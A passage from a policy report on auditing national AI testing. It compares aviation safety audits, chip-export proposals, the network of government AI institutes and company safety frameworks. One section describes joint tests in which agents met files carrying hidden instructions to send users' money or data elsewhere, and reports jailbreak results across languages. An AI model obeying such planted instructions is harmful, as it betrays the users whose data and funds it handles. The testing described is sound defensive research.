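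It is less clear whether states improve after a bad audit. Among states that ICAO audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. The average gain across all 89 cases was 4.9 points. ICAO interprets this as a positive effect of the audits, but scores fell in 44% of cases. The comparison also mixes states that began with good scores and states that began with bad ones, and an unusually bad score tends to be followed by a better one partly by chance.

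Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in a 2023 audit to 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. The higher figure comes from a validation mission, which checks whether a government has corrected known problems, so a new full audit might find others. Still, Nigerian officials knew exactly which deficiencies to work on, whereas an applicant's officials would not if a coalition merely told them "not yet".

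### An audit of AI testing

The eight elements apply to AI testing with little change. A hypothetical state, Merrow, has one frontier developer, a two-year-old testing law and a small testing institute. Auditors prepare 80 questions, ten for each element. Eight of the questions concern large data centres, which Merrow lacks, so 72 apply.

| Element | What auditors would look for | Satisfactory / applicable | Score |
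|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A law that lets the regulator demand access to a frontier model and delay its release | 9 / 10 | 90% |
| Regulations | Rules on which models need tests, which changes require a new test, and who receives the results | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Institutions | A testing body with secure funding, independence from developers and pay that keeps its staff | 7 / 9 | 78% |
| Staff | Specialists in biology, cyber security and loss of control, with recent training | 4 / 10 | 40% |
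| Tools | Computing power, secure premises and test material that developers have not seen | 5 / 8 | 63% |
| Approval | A written judgement on each model before release | 6 / 9 | 67% |
| Surveillance | Checks on models after release, and on outside testers | 3 / 8 | 38% |
| Resolution | Proof that developers fixed the dangers that tests uncovered | 2 / 8 | 25% |

Merrow has 9 + 8 + 7 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 44 satisfactory answers out of 72. Its score is 61%, not far below the world average for aviation.

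If the coalition admitted states that score at least 65%, Merrow would need 47 satisfactory answers out of 72, three more than it has. Its parliament and ministry could correct the three remaining unsatisfactory answers under legislation and regulations, which would raise the score to 65.3% and let Merrow join without its institute getting any better at testing models.

A separate minimum for the three implementation elements would prevent this. Merrow has 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 satisfactory answers out of 25 on those elements, or 44%. If the coalition required 50%, Merrow would need 13, and it could get the other two only by taking action, such as retesting a model after an update or making its developer fix a weakness and prove the fix.

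"Not applicable" answers create a different problem. A neighbour of Merrow with no frontier developer might face only 12 applicable questions and answer 11 satisfactorily. Its score of 92% would place it far above Merrow, although it has never examined a model. ICAO's formula works the same way, but nearly every state has some aviation to oversee, whereas most states have no frontier developer. A coalition should probably publish the number of applicable questions next to the score, or assess states without developers separately, with questions about how their governments choose and use foreign models.

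The coalition would also need its own version of the significant safety concern. The obvious trigger is a regulator learning of a severe risk and letting the release go ahead without recording a reason. That should count against Merrow even if it scored 95%.

Auditors would have to look beyond documents to find such a case. ICAO recently used case studies to train its auditors to tell a process that exists formally from one that a regulator actually applies. An auditor of AI testing could reconstruct the developer's last major release: when the institute got access, what it found, whom it told, and what the company changed. This takes longer than reading a statute, but there are so few leading developers that auditors would not have many releases to reconstruct.

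### Where aviation is an easier case

ICAO's auditors judge states against detailed standards that the states have already agreed to, while AI testing has only the Network's non-binding guidance. An AI auditor could establish that Merrow's institute wrote down its method and followed it, but would have trouble ruling that the method was wrong. For example, an auditor in 2026 would have no agreed standard for choosing among METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors would therefore have to ask modest questions about methods at first, but they could be strict about staff, access and follow-up from the beginning.

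Accident statistics also let researchers check whether high audit scores go with fewer accidents. ICAO counted 85 accidents in 2025 and IATA counted 51, but both publish a figure each year and divide it by roughly 38 million flights. Nobody has a comparable count of severe AI incidents, or an obvious number to divide it by. Even in aviation, the accident rate can fall while deaths rise. The rate of fatal accidents fell by 60% in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people. The worst outcomes from AI might not have happened even once by the time a coalition wanted to know whether its audit worked. A study like Spence's would then be impossible, and the coalition would have to rely on near misses, or on whether a second team of testers finds dangers that a certified regulator missed.

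Aviation also changes more slowly than AI. Airlines fly the same aircraft types for decades, so ICAO can revise its audit questions slowly. It was still using its 2020 edition at the end of 2024 and then gave states more than eight months to get used to the next one. Tests of AI models go out of date much sooner, so AI auditors should avoid questions about particular tests and ask how often the institute replaces its tests and who decides that one has become too easy.

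Aviation's advantage in auditors is smaller than it seems. More than 110 auditors took part in the recent training, but a poster published by ICAO (2025) lists only 14 for accident investigation. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* described unstable funding and heavy reliance on consultants and on staff lent by governments. But ICAO can draw on a large pool, because governments worldwide employ aviation inspectors and can nominate them. An AI coalition would have to recruit mostly from the Network's ten members. Auditors would often be examining institutes they had worked with or might soon work for, and their absence during audits would leave gaps in small teams at home.

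### The 737 MAX and the limits of a good score

The United States has long scored far above the world average in ICAO's audits. It also certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

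The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf, and Boeing's employees did much of it for the MAX. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, but FAA engineers who needed to know did not fully understand the final version. The FAA therefore approved a system it had not properly examined.

Delegation is normal in aviation, and ICAO allows a state to hand tasks to a regional body, another state or an industry organisation. The state remains responsible, however, and must keep enough staff to deal with that organisation and process the information it sends back. Surveillance, the seventh element, expressly covers people whom the authority has designated to act for it, so auditors had grounds to examine the FAA's arrangement with Boeing. But the scoring formula gives such problems very little weight. With 790 applicable questions, one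 unsatisfactory answer lowers the score by 0.13 points, and ten lower it by 1.3. A regulator could therefore fail at the task on which a new aircraft's safety depends and still have one of the highest scores in the world.

Other governments had relied on the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX, which was mutual recognition in practice. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day, European authorities followed, and the United States was the last of the three to act. The European safety agency then did its own assessment before letting the MAX fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA had. But no government gave the United States the equivalent of a Category 2 rating. Countries that depend on American aircraft could hardly have done so, and countries that depend on American models and chips would be in the same position. An AI coalition should therefore give its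 members a right to suspend recognition of a single model and test it themselves, since they are much more likely to use that right than to declare a major developer state's regulator unfit.

AI regulators are likely to delegate even more than the FAA did, because companies have most of the expertise, computing power and test results. A regulator could rely on an outside evaluator that itself depends on the company, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and an audit could still rate the regulator satisfactory for having a law, a tester and a written judgement.

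The audit could deal with this by assessing delegation separately instead of counting it in the average. Auditors would ask whether the regulator chooses the tests, whether the developer must report changes made after testing, whether outside testers send their full findings to the regulator without needing the developer's approval, and whether the regulator employs somebody who could redo the analysis. One unsatisfactory answer would be enough for a significant safety concern. Merrow had satisfactory answers to only four of its ten questions on staff, so it would probably fail the question about redoing the analysis even if its developer handed over everything it had.

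## Proposals to exchange chips for frontier AI regulation

Foreign governments take American and European aviation assessments seriously because their airlines want to fly to those markets. Advanced chips could give an AI coalition similar influence, since developers need them to train frontier models and few companies can make them. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would both make a state's chip supply depend on how it regulates frontier AI. The two proposals differ in what the state has to test and who checks compliance.

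### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe named "Chips for Peace" after "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting its dangers. The proposal's chip controls are meant to stop non-members from undercutting its other two commitments, domestic regulation and benefit sharing.

Domestic regulation includes the duty to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. If testing shows that a model adds nothing meaningful to large-scale risks, the coalition would leave its regulation to each member. If testing shows that it does add to those risks, members would need clear rules on whether and how a company may deploy it, although O'Keefe expects basic safeguards and ordinary policing to be enough in many cases. Because the duty covers models deployed in a member's territory as well as those developed there,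 it would also bind a country that has no AI companies but uses American models. That country would need its own testers or permission to rely on another member's results, and central inspectors and fellow members would check its compliance.

Benefit sharing is meant to compensate members for the cost of regulating. States that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to help the others, especially in the Global South, with subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the programme from the start. Some recipients feel the IAEA's equivalent fell short, and China may offer technology on easier terms. A state could, however, collect chips and model weights and then leave the coalition. Members can cut off access to a model on a foreign server, but they cannot easily recover chips already delivered.

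Finally, members would coordinate export controls to deny non-members frontier chips, and perhaps also large amounts of rented computing power and the weights of high-risk models. O'Keefe thought the arrangement might at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War, with added procedures to restrain the coalition's most powerful members.

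### The Secure Chips Agreement

Under Belfield's proposal, a company would notify its government of a planned frontier training run and, in later stages, submit a risk assessment, possibly as a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Evaluators could test the model during training as well as before release. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, so that nobody could hide a training run.

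An International AI Agency (IAIA), modelled on the IAEA, would harmonise these rules and monitor compliance. It would look mainly at companies and data centres, rather than at regulators as in the jurisdictional certification that Trager and colleagues proposed. It could begin by comparing a company's conduct with its published safety framework, for example by checking whether the company reached the level of security the framework requires. Later it would monitor chips remotely, and eventually carry out inspections. Belfield expects this to take a long time, since the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree its model inspection agreement. The IAIA would therefore rely heavily on documents in its early years, and in the aviation audits states produced documents much more readily than they enforced rules.

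The penalty would come from the Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to sell large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that has not been found compliant with IAIA standards. They could resume sales once the state complied, and ordinary chips would be exempt. The agreement copies a clause of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. A non-member could keep using the AI chips it had, but Belfield argues that each generation goes out of date so quickly that the state's developers would soon fall behind.

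He would introduce this condition last. Chip companies would first set up a registry of advanced chips, which could start with reports from just six firms. The second phase would add a record of who is responsible for each chip, backed by random audits, and the third would add security features built into the chips, such as a way to verify their location. Members would withhold chips from states outside the IAIA only in the fourth phase. The first three phases would also strengthen existing American export controls, so governments have reason to carry them out whatever they think of testing. But governments could also stop after the third phase, which would leave tighter export controls and no testing condition.

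Belfield expects resentment from large chip importers that lack effective frontier regulation, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Critics have long complained that the nuclear treaty unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. He thinks an IAIA without China is more likely than one with it, but argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, unlike existing controls.

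### Limiting training instead of testing models

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans until it is safe to do so. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold that Belfield uses and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek needed to train its V3 model.

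| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Training-limit agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's duty | Test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deployment | Assess risks before training; test models before release | Ban training above 10^24 operations; allow it above 10^22 only with approval |
| Who checks | Central experts, fellow members and the most powerful states | The IAIA | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body |
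| What a non-member loses | Frontier chips, and possibly cloud computing and high-risk models | Large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips | AI chips and the equipment to make them |

Like Belfield, Scher and colleagues count operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. By the time testers find a catastrophic capability, the model already exists, so governments also have to control its use. Inspectors would also have less to dispute in a count of operations than in METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

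Compute limits weaken over time because algorithms improve, historically cutting the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at the 10^24 limit could produce what now takes 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research, which O'Keefe and Belfield do not ask of members. Belfield's scheme has the same weakness, because he wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the largest models.

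### When joining pays

A simple model shows why the reliability of testing matters to a state that is deciding whether to join. Membership has a fixed value, V0, such as technical help. It is worth more as coverage, c, rises. Coverage is the share of the world's frontier AI capacity that is inside the coalition and credibly verified, and full coverage adds ΔV. Against this, the state pays C to comply, and there is a probability p that the coalition will wrongly find it in breach and impose a penalty F. Joining pays if

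V0 + ΔV·c > C + p·F

which means that coverage must exceed (C + p·F − V0) / ΔV.

Suppose V0 = 2, ΔV = 10, C = 4 and F = 20, all in billions of dollars. If an honest member has a 5% chance of a wrongful penalty, its expected loss is 1, and joining is worthwhile only if coverage exceeds (4 + 1 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 4 and coverage must exceed 0.6. The less reliable tests double the share of the world's frontier capacity that the coalition needs before joining is worthwhile. This makes a coalition harder to start, because a new one has little coverage.

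Cutting the penalty would attract members but encourage cheating. Suppose a member that secretly breaks the rules gains 4, saves the 4 it would have spent on compliance, spends 1 to hide the breach, and has a 50% chance of a penalty F. If p is the chance that a compliant member is wrongly penalized, complying is the better choice only if (0.5 − p)·F exceeds 7. When p is 0.05, the penalty must exceed 15.6, so a penalty of 20 deters cheating. When p is 0.2, it must exceed 23.3, so 20 is too low. Raising the penalty to 24 would deter cheating again but would also raise the coverage needed for joining to 0.68. Better tests would reduce both problems.

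The numbers are invented, but they can be compared with the real distribution of computing power. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), two countries, in practice the United States and China, hold about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. If computing power is a fair measure of frontier capacity, all other states together could reach coverage of only about 0.1. Even with reliable tests, a coalition that included neither country would have to raise the fixed value of membership from 2 to over 4 to make joining worthwhile.

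The model covers a single decision by one state, whereas real governments would have to guess who else will join, and each might wait for the others even if all would gain by joining. It assumes that every increase in coverage is worth the same, but the last reckless developer left outside could cause a disaster. It also gives staying outside a fixed value of zero. Under the chip proposals, that value would fall as more suppliers joined, which could bring in states that the model predicts would stay out.

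### Chips as a reward in 2026

O'Keefe and Belfield could assume that the United States and its allies controlled the supply of chips. In 2024, O'Keefe estimated that these countries accounted for over 90% of the supply chain's value. He warned that if China built an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened unless it admitted China.

Controlling where chips go after a sale has proved harder than controlling who makes them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls rely on governments being able to check how buyers use chips, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power, but provide none of these abilities. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access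 could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The claim needs confirmation. If it is true, the export controls have serious gaps, but China's leading developers also still want American chips and would see some value in a legal supply.

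Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same hardware. It cites DeepSeek's cheap, competitive models, but accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. It proposes combining chip controls with limits on large training runs and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud. A coalition that adopted this approach could withhold more than chips from non-members.

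Open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run, weaken the penalty in a different way. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers assessed Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026 on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. With their safeguards switched off for the test, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's average is slightly above the 16 steps Claude Opus 4.6 completed in AISI's tests in the spring, though the settings may not have been comparable.

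A non-member would therefore lose access to the best models but keep Kimi K3, which can sometimes take over a weakly defended company network. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a lot of hardware, so chip controls would limit how widely a non-member could use it. Under Chips for Peace, members would have to test Kimi K3 before companies deployed it in their territory. If it failed, they could stop local cloud providers from hosting it, but they could not recall copies. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using existing open models, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

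American export policy is a further obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chip controls already make access conditional, but the conditions have not included testing. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave 18 close allies preferential access, almost shut out countries under arms embargoes and capped imports for everyone else. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

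The November rule requires a licence to supply any data centre that will provide companies headquartered in China or another restricted country with more than the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences, with an exemption for recipients headquartered in the United States. Singapore belongs to the Network and its leader signed the September call for mandatory testing, but the licence requirement still applies to it. Washington was worried that chips would be diverted to China, and a country's testing record does little to ease that concern.

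The rule could still include a testing condition. Officials will review applications for the data centres case by case, and could also ask whether the buyer's government requires tests of frontier models. That would be quicker than founding an IAIA, but the United States alone would judge other countries' laws.

Buyers also have reason to doubt American promises. When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, it published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis. A government with similar fears about chips would value membership less and spend more on alternatives. A coalition could guarantee deliveries for a fixed period to any member that passes its checks, and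 require several members to agree before anyone stops deliveries. Otherwise a state could pay for a testing regime and still lose its chips because of a US decision unrelated to testing.

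## The network of government AI safety institutes

The chip proposals would need new agreements, and in Belfield's case a new agency, before anyone could judge a state's testing. The Network already exists, but membership in it only works as an entry term if it is some evidence of whether a state tests frontier models.

### Seoul, San Francisco and San Diego

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It declared an ambition to build a network "among key partners" and listed possible steps, such as sharing information about models and developing tests together. It set no criteria for membership and did not require anyone to test a model.

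The network's members are not quite the same as the Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy signed but take part only through the EU. Kenya did not sign, but according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US secretaries of state and commerce announced in September 2024 that it would be the last of the initial members. Capacity can't have been the deciding factor, because neither Kenya nor Australia had yet said clearly whether it would set up an institute. Australia has since done so.

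The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. In December 2025 its members met in San Diego, where they adopted the current name and Britain became coordinator. The British announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), called this a "re-focus" on the science of measurement. The members dropped "safety" from the name, and the Network now presents its work largely as a way to give businesses and governments the confidence to adopt AI. A state can contribute a lot to that goal without testing for severe risks.

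### How a state would join

Shortly before the first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) noted that the Network had no formal procedures for determining eligibility or making decisions, and argued that it was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as an organisation. CSIS described the default as consensus or opt-in projects. The members do not appear to have published any admission criteria since then, and the July 2026 membership list had the same ten names as in November 2024.

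CSIS proposed that applicants to the Network first show a minimum of expertise and capacity. Adan, Guest and Araujo preferred three tiers. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, countries with newer efforts would be associates, and other governments, companies and universities could be observers. If the Network adopted tiers, a coalition would have to decide which tiers satisfied its entry term.

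Several important states, including India, China and the United Arab Emirates, are not members of the Network. India announced its own safety institute in 2025, and the Network has tested models in two of India's languages, Hindi and Telugu. China presents an association of research bodies as its counterpart to the institutes. Adan, Guest and Araujo counted the United Arab Emirates among the countries developing AI close to the frontier.

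It is also unclear which states count as members of the network. If only the listed countries count, there are nine. If the EU's seat covers all its member states, there are 35, and Germany would meet the condition without having its own institute.

The coalition would therefore be telling applicants to join a body that has no application process. If the Network decided by consensus, any member could also block an applicant from the coalition without giving a reason.

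### Three joint exercises

Members have published three joint testing exercises, which are the best public evidence of what the institutes do together.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore (language tests) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (cyber) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | For fraud and leaks, two unnamed models, one of them closed |
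| Languages | Several | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |
| Subject | General knowledge, invented answers, multilingual ability | Response to harmful requests; cyber security | Agents' handling of fraud and private data; cyber security |

The main lesson from the 2024 pilot was that small differences in method, and in how testers optimise a model's performance, can change the results (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, 2024).

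*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests of February 2025. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments, to see whether that affected the results. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its grades.

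Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%, and were weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models warned the user but still supplied some of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues concluded that automated grading still needs human oversight, especially for mixed answers like these.

The July 2025 exercise tested agents. In the fraud and data-leak tests, each agent got simulated tools, such as a file reader, and 156 tasks per language (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to somebody else. To pass, an agent had to refuse a malicious task or complete an innocent one without obeying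 the hidden instruction. The better of the two models passed 46% of tasks on average across languages, and the other passed 23%.

Results differed partly because graders disagreed about what counts as safe. Two AI models graded the agents alongside human annotators. The first disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the second on 23 to 41%, with the highest rates in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. For example, if an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification, the humans failed it for partly complying, while some AI graders passed it because it had not finished. The AI graders were usually more lenient, though not in Mandarin. An institute that relied on them would therefore usually rate the same model as safer than one that used human annotators on the same transcripts.

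France and South Korea also ran their own variations. France used a different model and rewrote the graders' instructions, because the original prompt asked graders to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect. It also found that larger models usually passed more tasks than smaller ones.

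Chance also affects the results. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, if one treats the tasks as a random sample. Seah and colleagues reported a single run for each model and language, and warned that results were not the main purpose of the exercise.

The institutes' testing exercises were research projects that no institute could pass or fail. They also left out most of the severe risks. The cyber tests are relevant, but the others covered everyday crime, privacy and general ability rather than biological weapons or loss of control. In the first two exercises, the institutes tested models whose weights anyone could already download, so this was useful practice for pre-deployment testing rather than an example of it.

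### What members agree on

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) sets out eight points of consensus from the San Diego discussions. Evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it, and choose whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. They should check their results for errors, estimate uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and publish enough for others to repeat the work. They should report each evaluation separately and write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.

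The members left five questions open: what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a complete AI system rather than just the model inside it, and whether all evaluators should start from a "risk model", as some do. A risk model is a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. This last question matters most for an entry term, because without a required risk model, a state could follow all eight principles while carefully measuring something unrelated to severe risks.

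The guidance that members completed for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the Network's *Best Practice* (2026), is more detailed but narrow. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers, and assumes that evaluators will use existing tests. It does not cover how to interpret the results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, expert assessments of specialised skills, measurements of how a model tends to behave, or "human uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help.

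Those exclusions cover most of what a coalition would care about. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network is a test of an agent, and an uplift study is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen. According to the guidance, many of its practices also apply to agents, and members plan to work on agents next. For now, though, a coalition could not adopt the guidance as a standard for testing severe risks.

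A coalition could still borrow individual rules, such as the rule that evaluators should check automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample. The joint exercises showed that this check is necessary, and an auditor could verify fairly easily whether an institute does it.

### What members can demand from developers

In its 2024 comparison of the members, CSIS listed nine functions, such as research, testing and publishing guidelines. Most members planned to perform the first seven on the list. Only the EU had a regulatory role, through the European Commission's AI Office, which can investigate breaches of the AI Act. The act lets the Commission conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026.

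The other institutes have mostly depended on developers' consent to test models. In 2024 the director of the American institute said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on testing, though the US government has since changed its arrangements. Britain's AISI also tests models by agreement, and its access to American models has become disputed.

A company that cooperates willingly may give testers more help than a regulator could get through a formal request. But the company can also stop cooperating, and Adan, Guest and Araujo warned that companies might be less willing to make voluntary agreements with an institute if they knew it would share the results more widely. A coalition that required members to share results could therefore reduce access for the institutes that produce the most useful results. Institutes may also want to limit sharing, because tests of cyberattack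 or weapons capabilities touch on national security, and some members do not exchange intelligence with each other.

Government testers need skilled staff even if they have legal power, and in 2024 the two did not go together. CSIS put the British institute's budget at about £50 million a year, while most others had around $10 million. The British institute was the best funded but had no power to compel companies, and the regulator that was acquiring such power was still hiring. An entry term based only on membership would ignore these differences in staffing and legal power.

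### Does membership mean a state tests models?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports of the three exercises to record what each institute did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia, the EU, France, Japan and South Korea each ran tests in at least one exercise that others led. The reports document no model runs by Canada or Kenya. Both translated material, graded answers and analysed results, and Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks that Singapore ran in the 2025 exercise.

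Eight of the ten members have shown publicly that they can run a model through a set of tests. The other two may be able to as well. Canada, one of the two, is a rich country with a funded institute, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues stress that the documents cannot show whether it chose its role or had no alternative. Still, a coalition that used the list would be assuming that all ten can run such tests, which two have not shown publicly.

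There is less evidence on whether members test new frontier models before release. Britain does, as the Mythos Preview evaluation showed, and the American institute has done so too. Running an existing benchmark on a downloadable model is much less demanding, because testers do not have to negotiate access, work to a company's release date or handle weapons-related information, and nobody has to decide what to do if the result is bad.

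Members of the network do not have to take part in its exercises. The United States took no part in the July 2025 exercise and remained a member. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later published exercise, so a coalition relying on the published exercises would be judging most institutes on work more than a year old.

Requiring Network membership could also exclude a state that has competent testers and a law that makes companies submit their models. The coalition could look more closely at Network members with little testing experience, but it could admit a capable outsider only if it accepted evidence other than membership.

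### Should a coalition use the list anyway?

There is a reasonable case for basing a coalition's entry terms on the Network. It already exists, and its members already work together on getting comparable results from different testers, which would be a coalition's biggest problem. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site written before the Network's first meeting, suggested that the Network could lead to mutual recognition among its members. Taking part also seems to build skills. Kenya went from grading answers in one exercise to designing tasks in the next. If coalition membership brought access to chips or models, some governments would probably set up institutes to qualify.

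That last advantage is also the main danger. The members could pick Kenya over Germany in 2024 because little depended on the choice. If membership decided who could buy advanced chips, each admission would become a trade and security question, and foreign ministries would take over the decision from the scientists.

The United States already describes its participation in political terms. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute aims to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter "authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for US interests. Most governments pursue their interests in technical bodies, and the statement doesn't show that politics has distorted any test. But it suggests that the US government would be unlikely to let the testers decide who is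 admitted.

A condition might also make institutes less candid. The July 2025 exercise was valuable largely because members published what went wrong, including graders that were unreliable in particular languages and translation errors that broke the simulated tools. An institute whose government could lose its chip supply over poor results would have good reason not to disclose such problems.

The coalition would probably do better to use the Network's methods without its membership list. It could give an applicant's testers a publicly available model and a set of unfamiliar tasks, and ask them to run the tests, grade the answers and write a report. Two experienced institutes would complete the same work. Assessors would compare the transcripts and the reasons for each grade as well as the final scores, since a gap of a few points could be chance. States outside the Network could take this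 test, as could members such as Canada and Kenya.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend giving every participant in the Network direct access to the models and letting each lead at least one part of an exercise. This would produce similar evidence inside the Network. The coalition would then need to check separately whether the applicant can get a model before its release, because an exercise with public models cannot test that.

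## Company safety frameworks and the states behind them

When a government in a coalition tests models itself, other members can examine its testers. The coalition could instead ask each state to answer for the safety frameworks that its companies publish. Most of these frameworks stem from promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024, and several companies have since weakened theirs.

### What the companies promised

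On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Before the next summit, in Paris, each company agreed to publish a framework for severe risks. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe its safeguards. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold.

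The commitments gave governments a small role. Companies would seek their "home governments'" views on thresholds and share with them details too sensitive to publish, in both cases "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Britain helped to secure the commitments but is home government to none of the signatories. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Four companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty: eleven American, three Chinese, two South Korean, two Emirati, one French and one Canadian.

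The text also lets companies change their approach to anything in the numbered paragraphs if they publicly explain why. Because one of those paragraphs contains the promise not to deploy, a company could argue that it may withdraw even that promise as long as it gives reasons.

The deadline for publishing frameworks was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In early 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from eleven of the twenty signatories, including a draft from Elon Musk's xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices, and seven companies had published nothing. By December 2025 METR had added only Nvidia. Mistral, the leading developer in France, which hosted the Paris summit, was still missing.

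Companies that published a document did not always keep the promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, had not met every part of it, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Companies also fell short on earlier promises to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their public behaviour and found an average of 52%, and only 17% for protecting model weights. The 17% partly reflects secrecy, because a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would score badly.

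If a coalition had required a framework from every Seoul signatory, France would have failed the condition because Mistral had none. The United States would also have failed because of Inflection, most of whose staff had moved to Microsoft before the summit. The condition should cover companies that are building frontier models now, whether or not they signed.

### How the frameworks have changed

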